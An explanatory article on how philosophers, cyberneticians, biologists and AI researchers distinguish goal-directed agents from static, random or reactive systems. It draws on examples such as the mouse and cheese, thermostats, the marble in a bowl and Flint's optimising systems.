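# Goal-Directed, Static and Random Strategies: Telling Agents from Non-Agents

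## What are static, random and goal-directed strategies?

Goal-directed behaviour varies with circumstances in a way that tends to bring about one kind of outcome. An example is a hungry animal that reaches its food wherever the food is. Other things stay put, repeat one action whatever happens, or move at random, and few people would say they have goals. The founders of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, published a classification of behaviour along these lines in 1943. Since then, game theorists, biologists, philosophers and computer scientists have tried to distinguish agents, which are systems that act toward goals, from everything else.

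Many of their accounts rest on the notion of a strategy, which comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The economist Rasmusen (2009) defines a player's strategy as a rule for choosing an action at each moment of a game, given the information the player has. His example is an established dry cleaner, OldCleaner, that sets a high or a low price after seeing whether a rival has entered the market. OldCleaner has four possible strategies. It can charge a high price if the rival enters and a low price otherwise, do the reverse, charge a high price "No Matter What", or charge a low price "No Matter What". A strategy therefore covers situations that never arise. Someone who sees the rival enter and OldCleaner charge a high price cannot tell whether the price would have been the same without a rival.

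A strategy may also be partly random. Hammerstein, Hagen and Laubichler (2006), in *The Strategic View of Biological Agents*, describe the "behavior strategy" of game theory, a plan that assigns a probability to each available choice in every situation. They compare it to a recipe in which the cook, at some step, flips a coin to choose between mild and hot spicing.

In symbols, a strategy π assigns to each action *a* a probability π(*a* | *h*), where *h* is the history of observations so far. Computer scientists call the same thing a policy. The kinds of strategy differ in how π depends on *h*:

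- A static strategy gives the same output whatever the system observes.
- A random strategy picks actions by chance, with probabilities that do not depend on what the system observes. Mathematically, a strategy that always repeats one action is the extreme case, with all the probability on that action.
- A goal-directed strategy makes actions vary with circumstances in a way that tends to bring about one kind of outcome.

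These kinds leave a gap, because a system can respond to the world without serving any evident goal. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) give an example with an object in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The object goes straight until it faces a wall, then turns left. Its moves depend on what is in front of it, so the rule is neither static nor random, but it doesn't steer the object toward any of the balloons. This is a reactive rule, meaning a fixed mapping from observations to actions that is described without mentioning a goal.

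The same behaviour can often be described either with or without mentioning a goal. A thermostat starts heating when the temperature falls below its setting, which is a reactive rule, but it also keeps the temperature near that setting, which sounds like a goal. Orseau and colleagues give an agent's policy and a "device" (a system described by its input-output rule) the same mathematical form, a function from histories to output probabilities. Because the form is the same, one has to look at what a system's actions bring about to tell whether it is goal-directed.

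### The mouse and the cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a very small example of what to look for. A mouse sits at the centre of a grid, and a block of cheese is to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse sees which side the cheese is on, then moves left or right. It has four simple strategies.

| Strategy | How often the mouse gets the cheese | What the move reveals about the cheese |
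|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 50% | 0 bits |
| Flip a coin | 50% | 0 bits |
| Go to the cheese | 100% | 1 bit |
| Go away from the cheese | 0% | 1 bit |

The last column is the mutual information between the cheese's position and the mouse's move. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) describes this as the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing another. An onlooker who knows the mouse's strategy but cannot see the cheese has one bit of uncertainty about its position, because the two possible positions are equally likely. Seeing the mouse's move removes all of that uncertainty if the strategy is "go to the cheese" and none of it if the strategy is "always go left".

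For the cheese's side *S* and the mouse's direction *D*, the formula is

I(S; D) = Σ p(s, d) · log₂( p(s, d) / (p(s) · p(d)) ),

with the sum running over all combinations of side and direction. Under "go to the cheese" only two combinations occur, left with left and right with right, each with probability ½. If side and direction were independent, each would have probability ¼. The ratio is 2, its logarithm is 1, and the sum is ½ + ½ = 1 bit. Under the coin flip all four combinations have probability ¼, exactly as independence requires, so every logarithm is 0. The same happens with "always go left".

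Engineers call the zero-bit cases open-loop control. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, define this as control in which the controller's state shares no information with the state of the thing it controls. They call an open-loop controller pure if it always does one thing, like the static mouse, and mixed if it chooses by chance, like the random mouse. In closed-loop control, the shared information is above zero. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), this requires both a sensor that carries information about the system and an action that depends on the sensor. A blind mouse lacks the sensor, while a sighted mouse that goes left regardless of what it sees has the sensor but doesn't use it. Both score 0 bits, so the score can't be used to determine whether a mouse is unable to see or doesn't respond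 to what it sees.

The bottom row of the table is awkward because a mouse that always goes away from the cheese responds to the cheese's position as reliably as a mouse that always goes to it. Touchette and Lloyd describe a closely parallel case, in which a controller reads a single binary digit and is meant to set it to 0 by flipping it when the reading is 1 and leaving it alone when the reading is 0. The digit always ends at 0 if the sensor is perfect and at 1 if the sensor is always wrong. Both sensors carry full information and make the final state equally certain, but the second leads to the wrong state.

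Their main theorem limits the uncertainty that closed-loop control can remove to the most that open-loop control could remove, plus the information the controller gathers. In the binary example, open-loop control can remove nothing, so one bit of information removes at most one bit of uncertainty. The same arithmetic applies to the mouse problem if the final digit stands for hit or miss. A hit and a miss are equally likely if the mouse doesn't respond to the cheese. By responding, it can make the result certain, but the theorem does not determine whether that result is a hit or a miss.

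So responsiveness alone does not show that a mouse is pursuing the cheese. A responsive mouse may be pursuing something else, and one that always ends up away from the cheese might well be avoiding it. MacDermott and colleagues accept a version of this point. Under their measure, a policy that always fails can score as high as one that always succeeds, though they mention that a minus sign could mark the failures.

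Success alone is no better evidence of a goal. Suppose the cheese is on the left nine times in ten. "Always go left" now succeeds 90% of the time, though its moves still carry 0 bits of information about where the cheese is. The coin flip still succeeds half the time, and any random mix of left and right does worse than always going left. (Touchette and Lloyd prove the corresponding result for uncertainty, that in open-loop control no random choice of action reduces it more than the best fixed action.) The static mouse succeeds only because the cheese is usually on the left, and it fails whenever the cheese is on the right. Moves suggest a goal when they change with the position of the cheese and reach it either way.

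Real cases rarely fit the table exactly. MacDermott and colleagues consider a mouse that goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the mouse succeeds 80% of the time, and by the formula above its move carries about 0.28 bits. It does better than a fair coin but is unreliable. An observer also needs more than one trial, because three of the four strategies in the table are consistent with a mouse going left when the cheese is on the left. Ten successes in a row would make the coin flip a poor explanation, since it produces such a run once in 1,024 attempts, and a single success on the right would rule out "always go left".

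### Nature as a player

Game theorists usually model processes that pursue no goal by adding a player called nature. Rasmusen calls it a "pseudo-player" that takes random actions at set points in the game, with set probabilities. In his dry-cleaning game, nature produces a recession with probability 0.3 and a normal economy with probability 0.7. Nature has no payoff, so no outcome is better or worse for it. *Multiagent Framework*, a chapter of an AI textbook, likewise defines nature as an agent without preferences, and counts agents who do not act strategically as part of nature.

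An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* shows what the label means in practice. A traveller must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, one has falling rocks with a 10% chance of killing whoever crosses, and one has cobras with a 20% chance of a fatal bite. The traveller can study the rocks and the snakes and work out the odds, because neither is trying to influence the traveller's choice. If an armed pursuer on the far bank will also be waiting at one of the bridges, the odds are no longer fixed, because they depend on what the pursuer expects the traveller to do. If the safe bridge is the obvious choice, the pursuer will wait there, and if that makes the rocky bridge attractive, the pursuer can work that out too.

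A random or static strategy can be the best choice for an agent with a definite goal. The solution to the fugitive's problem involves randomising among the bridges, and a shop may hold its price high whatever its rival does because that is most profitable. Calling a strategy static or random describes how its actions depend on observations, and does not by itself show that the system has no goal.

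"Strategic" also needs care, because its meaning varies. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2018), in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, report that game theorists mostly reserve it for agents who model other agents and their incentives. Agents who follow a fixed rule, such as always telling the truth, or who choose uniformly at random, are nonstrategic. This leads to the phrase "nonstrategic strategy", which they call "oxymoronic-seeming". The mouse that goes to the cheese is goal-directed but nonstrategic in this sense, because the cheese has no incentives to consider. *Multiagent Framework* uses the word more broadly, for any agent that bases its decisions on its goals or utilities, so the mouse could qualify.

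### Strategies without deliberation

The definition of a strategy doesn't require the mouse to think about cheese, though it might. This made the concept useful to biologists. In 1930 the geneticist R. A. Fisher asked why many species have about as many males as females even where most males never mate. He answered that members of the scarcer sex leave more descendants on average, so selection favours parents who produce that sex until the numbers even out. Which sex it is best for a parent to produce therefore depends on what other parents produce. Game theory deals with this kind of problem, although no parent reasons about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) dates the first explicit use of game theory in evolutionary biology to Richard Lewontin in 1961, and credits John Maynard Smith and George Price with popularizing the idea of an evolutionarily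 stable strategy in 1973. Once nearly the whole population follows such a strategy, a rare mutant cannot displace it.

Maynard Smith and Price analysed contests between a "Hawk", which attacks and keeps fighting until it is hurt or its opponent backs down, and a "Dove", which retreats as soon as its opponent attacks. Both are strategies because they are rules that link situations to actions. An animal follows whichever rule it inherited, and selection among these rules plays the role that rational choice plays in economics.

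Hammerstein and colleagues point out that the concept of a strategy therefore does not include the idea of "doing well". Whether a strategy is any good depends on the process that produced it, which may be evolution, learning, reasoning or even an astrologer's advice. For example, when certain caterpillars eat wild radish, the plant's new leaves contain ten times the usual concentration of mustard oil, a resource-intensive toxin that deters further feeding. The plant's rule is to put more into defence if it senses an attack, and it can follow this rule without deliberating.

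Male Pacific salmon come in two types. Some mature early and stay small ("jacks"), while others mature late and grow into large fighters with hooked jaws ("hooknoses"). Three kinds of rule could each produce this mix. A genetic difference might fix a male's type from the start, something like a coin flip might settle it, or the male might respond to a cue about his own condition. Biologists at first favoured the genetic explanation, and breeding experiments seemed to support it. Later work suggested that males respond to a cue, their fat reserves at an early age. Those with enough fat tend to become jacks, and the rest spend another year feeding at sea.

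### Agents and living things

Whether something is an agent depends on whether it acts toward goals, not on whether it is a living organism. The cobras under the bridge are alive, but the traveller can still treat them exactly like falling rocks. An agent also need not be an organism. Many economists count as an agent anything that they can accurately describe as maximising a utility function, a numerical score over outcomes that stands for a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "a person, a bear, a bee, a firm or a country" as candidates, and a firm is not an organism, even if organisms run it.

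Biehl (2017), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, starts from the observation that the same physical laws hold in a region that contains a human being and in one that does not, so the difference must lie in how the matter in the region is organised and what it does. Following earlier work, Biehl takes agents to be entities that act, perceive and pursue goals. Being a coherent entity, in the sense that the presence of each part makes the other parts more probable, is not enough. A living body is coherent in this sense, but so is a soap bubble, which Biehl does not count as an agent.

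Orseau et al. and MacDermott et al. offer calculations for telling agents from non-agents. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) doubts that behaviour can in principle settle which systems are agents, and holds that a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many different ways. A separate question is whether all living systems, and only living systems, are agents. Even if all living systems and no others behaved like agents, that might not settle the question. The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha, in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026), distinguishes the claim that organisms really are agents from the weaker claim that they merely act as if they were.

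## How did cybernetics separate purposeful behaviour from passive and random behaviour?

Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the 1943 classification to wartime work by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they then wrote a short essay about behaviour in general, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). The essay proposed studying any object, living or not, through its input and output, deliberately ignoring what was inside. Input is any outside event that modifies the object, and output is any change that the object produces in its surroundings.

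They defined behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. That covers nearly everything, so they split it into two classes, then split one of those in two, and so on, for four divisions in all.

| Division | Where the line falls | The authors' examples |
|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | Whether the object supplies the energy of its output | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
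| Purposeful or random (active behaviour only) | Whether one may interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal | Purposeful: a target-seeking torpedo. Not purposeful: a clock, a gun fired at random |
| Feedback or no feedback (purposeful behaviour only) | Whether signals from the goal correct the behaviour while it is under way | Feedback: a machine that steers by the light of its target. No feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
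| Predictive or non-predictive (feedback behaviour only) | Whether the object acts on where the goal is going to be | Predictive: a cat chasing a mouse. Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

### Active or passive

In active behaviour, the object itself supplies the energy for its output. That energy may have come from elsewhere and been stored in the object, as long as the input doesn't power the output directly. Passive behaviour includes objects that are just pushed, like a thrown stone, and objects that steer using energy that stays outside them, like a soaring bird.

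The bird is a problem for the scheme because only active behaviour can count as purposeful. A bird that rides a rising current while looking for prey therefore can't be purposeful during the glide, however well it steers. Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, use a very similar case as a model of goal-directedness. They compare a leaf, which goes wherever the wind blows it, with a sailing boat, which can travel against the wind by zigzagging. The boat differs from the leaf because its direction doesn't depend on the wind's direction, even though the wind powers both.

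Whether an object counts as active or passive also depends on where its boundary is drawn. *The Teleological Mechanism*, a forum post that restates the 1943 scheme, asks whether a plant is passive because its energy comes from the sun or active because it runs on energy it has stored. The clause about stored energy suggests that it is active. Similarly, a thermostat by itself is a switch that controls energy from another source, but a thermostat together with a furnace and a tank of oil is active. Cyberneticians soon lost interest in this division. An early account of the field, *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, calls considerations of energy "immaterial" because it was information that went around the circuit.

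### Purposeful or random

Active behaviour is purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal, which is a final condition in which the object reaches a "definite correlation" in time or space with some other object or event. Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that this was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but they kept the concept because of voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass of water selects that purpose and the movements follow, without the person commanding particular muscles to contract in a particular order. They argued that purpose in this case is a physiological fact, not an arbitrary interpretation. This claim is stronger than the definition, and it relies on knowing what happens inside the person, which the input-output method was supposed to do without.

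"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" rejected the view that all machines are purposeful. People build clocks for a purpose, but a clock's movement has no final condition that it works toward. A gun can be used for a purpose, but it can also be fired at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful because the mechanism itself guides it toward the target. Engineers had coined the word "servomechanism" for machines like this.

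"Random" is an odd label for the other side of the division, since a clock is about as far from random as a machine can be. Its hands advance in the same way whatever happens in the room, which makes it much closer to a static strategy. The authors conceded that each of their divisions picks out one interesting feature and leaves "an amorphous remainder", and "random" here means only "active and not purposeful". De Florio (2014), in *Behavior, Organization, Substance*, fills the category with a better example, a source of radiation. (The 1943 essay also mentions the roulette wheel, a device designed for purposelessness. A wheel spun by hand gets its energy from the hand, though, so it ought to be passive.)

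The classification has no branch for static objects, because behaviour requires change. There is also a case in biology for denying that static objects have goals. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, agrees with the biologist Ernst Mayr that only activities and processes can have goals. It makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

### Feedback, and how a thermostat works

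In the broad engineering sense, feedback means that some of a machine's output returns to it as input. If the returning signal adds to the original one, as in some amplifiers, the feedback is positive. In negative feedback, the gap between the object's present state and the goal controls what the object does next, so that its behaviour works to reduce the gap. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological", which traditionally means "explained by ends", for behaviour controlled by negative feedback. They wanted to free the word from the idea that a future event can cause an earlier one. Their definition avoids that idea because the gap that controls the behaviour exists in the present.

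The thermostat is the standard example, and it is much older than cybernetics. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes a report from 1624 about the inventor Cornelis Drebbel, who claimed to have built a furnace that would hold its fire at any desired heat. A simple household thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts when warmed, so the strip bends as the temperature changes. When the room is too cold, the strip touches an electrical contact and the heater comes on. As the room warms, the strip bends away and breaks the contact, which switches the heater off. The heater's output, warmth, feeds back as the thermostat's input.

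A heater of this kind is either on or off. Other controllers make the correction proportional to the gap, and a little arithmetic then shows how feedback can fail. Let *e* be the gap between the goal and the present temperature, and suppose that at each step the controller changes the temperature by *k* times the gap. The next gap is

e(next) = (1 − k) · e.

Suppose the room is 4 degrees too cold. With k = 0.5, the gap shrinks from 4 to 2, then 1, then 0.5. With k = 1.5, the controller overshoots but still settles, as the gap goes from 4 to −2, then 1, then −0.5. With k = 2.5, each correction widens the gap, from 4 to −6, then 9, then −13.5. The controller has the right goal and accurate information about the gap, but it drives the room away from the goal because its corrections are too large.

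"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) describes the same failure in a machine that chases a moving light. If the machine badly overshoots when the light turns, it receives a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots again, and swings more and more widely until it misses. The paper compares this to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. The patient seems normal at rest, but when the patient tries to carry a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings in growing arcs as it gets closer, and the water spills. From this analogy alone, the paper suggests that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

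The 1943 essay describes purposeful behaviour without feedback, but also holds that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. It reconciles these claims by requiring some signal from the goal at some point, but allowing that signal to stop before the movement begins. A snake, for example, sees a frog and then strikes too fast for a nerve impulse to travel from its eye to its brain and on to its muscles in time to change the strike. A mouse that looks once to see where the cheese is and then runs with its eyes shut would also belong in this category. Its run carries a full bit of information about the cheese, so it counts as closed-loop control in the information-theoretic sense, although nothing corrects the run on the way. "Feedback" in the 1943 essay therefore has a narrower meaning than "closed loop" in later theory.

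Defining goal-directedness by feedback works less well when the goal doesn't exist. A salmon may swim toward the stream where it hatched even after the stream has dried up. The fish can't receive any signal from the stream, but biologists would still describe its journey as directed there. Okasha thinks such cases undermine any definition of goal-directedness based on feedback alone. Mayr thought that negative feedback makes goal-directed processes more precise but doesn't make them goal-directed.

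### Prediction

An amoeba follows a source to its current position, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse will be. Rosenblueth and colleagues called the cat's behaviour first-order prediction because it involves only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a bow or a sling requires prediction of a still higher order.

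"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" argues that an animal's senses limit what it can predict. On this account, a bloodhound following a trail makes no predictions, because prediction needs information about time as well as space, and the dog can smell only where the quarry has been and how strong the scent is. The nervous system sets a further limit. According to the paper, a rat or a dog probably cannot manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and this may account for part of the gap between humans and other mammals. The paper offers no experiment to support either suggestion.

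Prediction makes up for a weakness in plain feedback, which responds only after something has gone wrong. Busseniers and colleagues list two other remedies. Buffering means keeping reserves that absorb shocks, and feedforward control means acting before a disturbance takes effect.

None of the four divisions separates organisms from machines, and the authors didn't intend them to. They found the same broad classes of behaviour in both, with differences only in narrow classes. For example, no known organism rolls on wheels, and no machine of 1943 could write a Sanskrit–Mandarin dictionary. They saw deep differences only in structure, as organisms consist largely of big, complex protein molecules, while machines are mostly metal. They wrote that whether scientists should always study the two by the same methods would depend on whether one group had some unique characteristic that the other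 lacked, and that none had appeared so far.

### Taylor's objection

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked nearly every step of this argument. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that if behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, a static object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. He also objected to the essay's definition of a goal, which depends on the word "correlation", a term the essay uses once and never defines. Taylor noted that in ordinary usage, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship.

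Read that way, the definition excludes very little. A clock's behaviour is active, because its spring supplies its energy. Eventually the clock runs down and stops, say at ten past four, and this is a final condition in which the hands have a definite position relative to the dial and the rest of the room. The 1943 paper ruled clocks out because there is no final condition toward which a clock's movement "strives", but striving was what it set out to define. The phrase "may be interpreted" doesn't help either, because one can interpret any state an object ends up in as its goal.

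Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied to Taylor that October in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that there seemed to be little in their essay to which he did not "emphatically object". In a passage quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, they described a car that follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it makes to the analysis whether a human being drives the car or mechanical sense organs and controls guide it.

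The car example is more convincing than the 1943 definition. The car turns when the man turns, and a stopped clock does nothing similar. Someone who watched only the car's movements would have the same reasons to call it purposeful whether or not it had a driver. But the example doesn't show that a car with a driver and one without are alike in every respect that matters to purpose, which was the point at issue.

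In a rejoinder, Taylor accepted that he should have given his own account of purpose, and supplied one based on belief and desire, neither of which has to be conscious. If a man's chair collapses under him, we may say that he believed it would hold him even though he never thought about it. Taylor also held to his earlier point that it is hard to pick out the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. He added that the cybernetic idea wasn't new, because the philosopher R. B. Perry had discussed a virtually identical thesis in 1917, including the examples of the thermostat and the steam-engine governor.

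Taylor's account easily classifies the salmon as purposeful, provided that a salmon can have something like a belief about a stream. It also excludes the stopped clock, but it probably excludes amoebas and torpedoes too, and it requires an observer to know about a system's inner states before calling it purposeful. Rosenblueth and Wiener wanted a concept that scientists could apply by observing a system from the outside, while Taylor thought such observation was not enough. The example of the car could not settle the disagreement, because both sides agreed about how the car would move.

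### From branches to a scale

Later systems theorists tended to arrange systems in levels. De Florio recounts that the economist Kenneth Boulding named his levels after typical members, including the thermostat, the cell, the plant, the animal and the human.

In 1971 Russell Ackoff, a management systems theorist, published a scale of systems that deals more directly with purpose. It starts with static systems, such as a table, to which nothing happens. A state-maintaining system, such as a heating system with a thermostat, reacts differently to different events, but it has only one possible reaction to each, and all its reactions return it to the same state. A goal-seeking system has a choice of means, because it can respond in different ways to the same event until it produces a particular outcome. Purposive systems pursue several goals that have something in common. Only systems that are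 purposeful in Ackoff's sense, such as human beings, can change their goals while conditions stay the same, and so choose ends as well as means.

"Purposeful" therefore covers far less for Ackoff than it did for Rosenblueth and colleagues in 1943. They treated a torpedo that can only home in on its target as a model of purposeful behaviour, but it would rank well below the top of Ackoff's scale because it cannot decide to do something else. Unlike the 1943 scheme, Ackoff's scale has a clear place for static systems, but it has no level for random ones. To place a system at the higher levels, an observer must also know what else it could have done in the same circumstances, which a single run of behaviour doesn't reveal.

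### Persistence, plasticity and the ball in the bowl

Another group of writers kept the cybernetic ambition but tried to tighten the definition, so that ending up somewhere would no longer be enough. Gerd Sommerhoff, in a book of 1950 on theoretical biology, wanted an account that would apply equally to people, to organisms without intentions and to machines. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, writing in 1953, emphasised the range of circumstances in which a system would still reach its goal. Ernest Nagel, another philosopher, gave the approach its best-known form in 1961 and 1977. He named two signs of a goal-directed system:

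- Persistence: when something pushes the system off course, the system adjusts, within limits, so as to get back on course.
- Plasticity: the system can reach the same end by different paths or from different starting points.

Nagel's main illustration was the water content of mammals' blood, which Bedau simplifies in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Blood is about 90% water. The kidneys remove water from it and the muscles release water into it. When an animal drinks or sweats, both rates change in ways that bring the water content back toward 90%. This behaviour is persistent because a correction follows each disturbance, and plastic because the correction works from above or below 90% and after many kinds of disturbance.

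The stopped clock now fails the test because, if someone moves its hands from ten past four to six o'clock, they stay there. The hands would have to return to ten past four to show that it was the clock's goal.

A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, so its behaviour is plastic. If someone flicks it, it rolls up the side and then settles at the bottom again, so its behaviour is also persistent. It passes both tests about as well as the kidneys do, but almost nobody thinks it has a goal. A pendulum coming to rest passes in the same way. Nagel himself wrote that if restoring an equilibrium were enough, the description would apply to "well nigh all processes" and would no longer distinguish anything.

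Even if we accept that marbles have very simple goals, Bedau objects that the account would also get faulty systems wrong. A thermostat with a jammed mechanism might persistently hold a room at 35 degrees, and the account would have to treat 35 degrees as its goal instead of calling the thermostat broken. Saying that a system has a goal when some person cares about the end state doesn't help either. Undiscovered species have goals that nobody cares about, and caring whether the marble returns to the bottom doesn't give the marble a goal.

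### Nagel's independence condition

Nagel's solution, which he took from Sommerhoff, was to add a third requirement. The variables that govern a goal-directed system must be independent, or "orthogonal", meaning that, within limits, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. A marble in a bowl fails this requirement because its position fixes the force that pulls it back. In the case of the blood, no law of physics links a given concentration of water to a given rate of removal by the kidneys, so the body has to make that link.

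It is unclear which variables Nagel meant. Bedau works through the possible readings, using a series of strange pendulums.

| What has to be independent | Does it exclude the marble? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of the variables that govern the system | Yes | It admits a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature |
| At least two restoring forces | Yes | It admits a pendulum with a steel bob that swings above a magnet |
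| At least two restoring forces that also work in coordination | Yes | It excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the blood and not to each other |
| The disturbing forces and the restoring forces | Yes | It excludes most real goal-directed systems, in which restoring forces match disturbing ones |
| The same, ignoring any balance that the system itself brings about | No | A bowl brings about a balance too |

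Nagel adopted the last reading after criticism, and defended it using the example of the governor that James Watt used on steam engines. Two weighted arms spin with the engine. As the engine speeds up, the arms spread and close the steam valve, which slows the engine down. Nagel observed that when the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. The balance between them comes from how the machine is built, not from a law of nature alone.

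Bedau replies that if the bowl is broken, the marble no longer returns to the bottom after a push. The balance between disturbing and restoring forces therefore depends on the bowl's structure, just as it depended on the governor's. This seems right, though a defender of Nagel might say that the governor has one part that detects the speed and another that acts on it, while the bowl has no such parts. But this adds a condition about internal mechanism, and Nagel was looking for something that observers could identify from behaviour.

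Requiring complexity doesn't work any better. Robert Van Gulick proposed that the causal link between disturbance and restoration must not be "simple and direct", which excludes the marble. Bedau imagines a pendulum that hangs on a rubber band from a balloon above an electromagnet. The length of the band depends on the temperature of the room, which depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge. The causal links are very indirect, but the pendulum is no more purposeful than an ordinary one.

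Bedau concludes that goal-directedness also depends on value. A woodpecker's search for grubs is good for the woodpecker, and a governor is good for the people who use the engine, but the marble's return to the bottom of the bowl need not be good for anything. If the same marble and bowl served as an animal's organ of balance, the marble would move in the same way, but its motion would be part of a goal-directed system. The value criterion excludes the ordinary marble, but it no longer defines goals by behaviour. It also requires an account of which things can be better or worse off, and Bedau does not attempt a full one.

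Okasha likewise doubts that any version of the approach can exclude the marble, identify a single goal for each process and still allow for goals that a system never reaches. He thinks the underlying problem is that actual behaviour is compatible with too many different goals.

### Far from equilibrium

The marble can stay at the bottom of the bowl without a supply of energy, whereas a living body needs energy to maintain its state. Heylighen (2022) uses this difference in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* to define a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor of a dynamical system. An attractor is a region of possible states that a system can enter but does not leave by itself, and "far from equilibrium" means that the system needs a continuing supply of energy to remain there. The attractor accounts for persistence, because the system returns to it after disturbances, and for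 plasticity, because the system approaches it from many directions.

The energy requirement excludes the marble. Busseniers and colleagues, including Heylighen, likewise distinguish a goal from the natural equilibrium of a ball resting at the bottom of a pit. A mammal, by contrast, has to keep using energy to hold its blood at 90% water, and this regulation stops when it dies. Rosenblueth and colleagues had also used energy to define purpose in 1943, but they asked where an action's energy came from, whereas Heylighen's definition depends on whether the end state needs energy to maintain it.

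This condition is probably too broad. Bedau mentions the vortex that forms over a bathtub drain, which lasts only as long as water keeps flowing into it. A vortex is not at equilibrium and can re-form after a disturbance, but few people would say it was trying to do so. Busseniers and colleagues also require the direction to be one that the system chooses "or appears" to choose. The words "or appears" reintroduce the observer's interpretations, to which Taylor objected.

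### Optimising systems and retargetability

Alex Flint, writing about artificial intelligence in *The ground of optimization*, counts a ball in a valley as an optimising system and then measures how it differs from an agent. He defines an optimising system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, the "basin of attraction", and continues to do so despite disturbances along the way. A team of builders with materials and a blueprint also qualifies, because if someone removes a wall, the builders put it back. So does a program that finds the square root of two by repeated correction, because it will still arrive at 1.414 if someone overwrites its current estimate mid-calculation. A satellite does not qualify, because it has no tendency to return to its old orbit after a nudge.

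Flint then describes several ways in which optimising systems vary. One is robustness, the range of disturbances a system can absorb. The ball still reaches the bottom if its position or speed changes, but not if a barrier blocks the slope or the ball is turned into a cube. A system that also includes a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can handle the barrier too, because the robot will lift the ball over it. The difference is one of degree, and Flint describes a continuous series of systems between these two.

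Retargetability, or redirectability, distinguishes them more sharply. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change could give it a different target while leaving it an optimising system. Changing a few memory registers in a robot can make it carry a vase to a different place. A change that small generally won't make a ball roll to a different part of the valley. A tree is somewhere in between, because giving it leaves of another shape would mean altering the genetic code in all of its cells at once.

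So the ball is an optimising system but not a retargetable one. This is a promising way to express the intuition that a ball has no goal of its own, since a retargetable system's target depends on a small part that one can change separately from everything else. A thermostat is fairly close to the robot, because a small turn of the dial gives it a new target. But retargetability can't be a strict requirement for having a goal. An animal that keeps its blood at 90% water would be no less goal-directed if nobody could easily reset the mechanism. A very shallow dish raises the opposite problem, because a slight tilt moves its lowest point a long way and so seems to retarget the ball, though tilting a dish moves far more matter than changing a memory register does.

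Flint's definition fits a standing goal, such as keeping a room warm, better than one tied to a date, such as winning a particular election. It also does not explain what makes some optimising systems agents. Flint counts the tree as an optimising system but not as a goal-directed agent. Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, describes agents as "trying" to make changes, unlike a ball rolling into a valley, but keeps the word in quotation marks. Its page *Defining optimization* still lists an exact definition of optimisation among the group's core research problems.

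### Is life one of the branches?

*The Teleological Mechanism* uses the 1943 scheme to pick out systems that "care" about something, meaning those whose behaviour is active, purposeful and controlled by feedback. These include humans, plants and bacteria, but also evolution and many types of machine. In the comments on the post, one reader asked what distinguishes living from non-living matter in terms of basic physics. Another suggested using the scheme to define life as active systems, as active and purposeful systems, or as active, purposeful systems that use feedback, and then seeing which definition was most useful and whether its members seemed to belong together.

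The 1943 examples include counterexamples to all of these definitions. A gun fired at random is active, and a target-seeking torpedo is active, purposeful and guided by feedback, so even the narrowest definition would count some weapons as alive. A soaring bird is classed as passive, so all of the definitions would exclude it while it soars. The commenter who made the suggestion didn't expect it to succeed either, and suspected that what people mean by "life" is "orthogonal" to the classification, with living things scattered across its boundaries.

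## How can an observer calculate whether a system is an agent or a mechanism?

An observer can ask which kind of description best predicts a system, instead of looking for a special feature of its behaviour. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) described three ways to make such predictions. With the physical stance, the observer uses the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. With the design stance, the observer assumes the system will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. With the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what such an agent ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts it will act to get what it wants.

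Chess shows why the intentional stance is useful. A typical position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering. Someone playing against a computer can ignore the rest by assuming that it wants to win, without knowing anything about its program.

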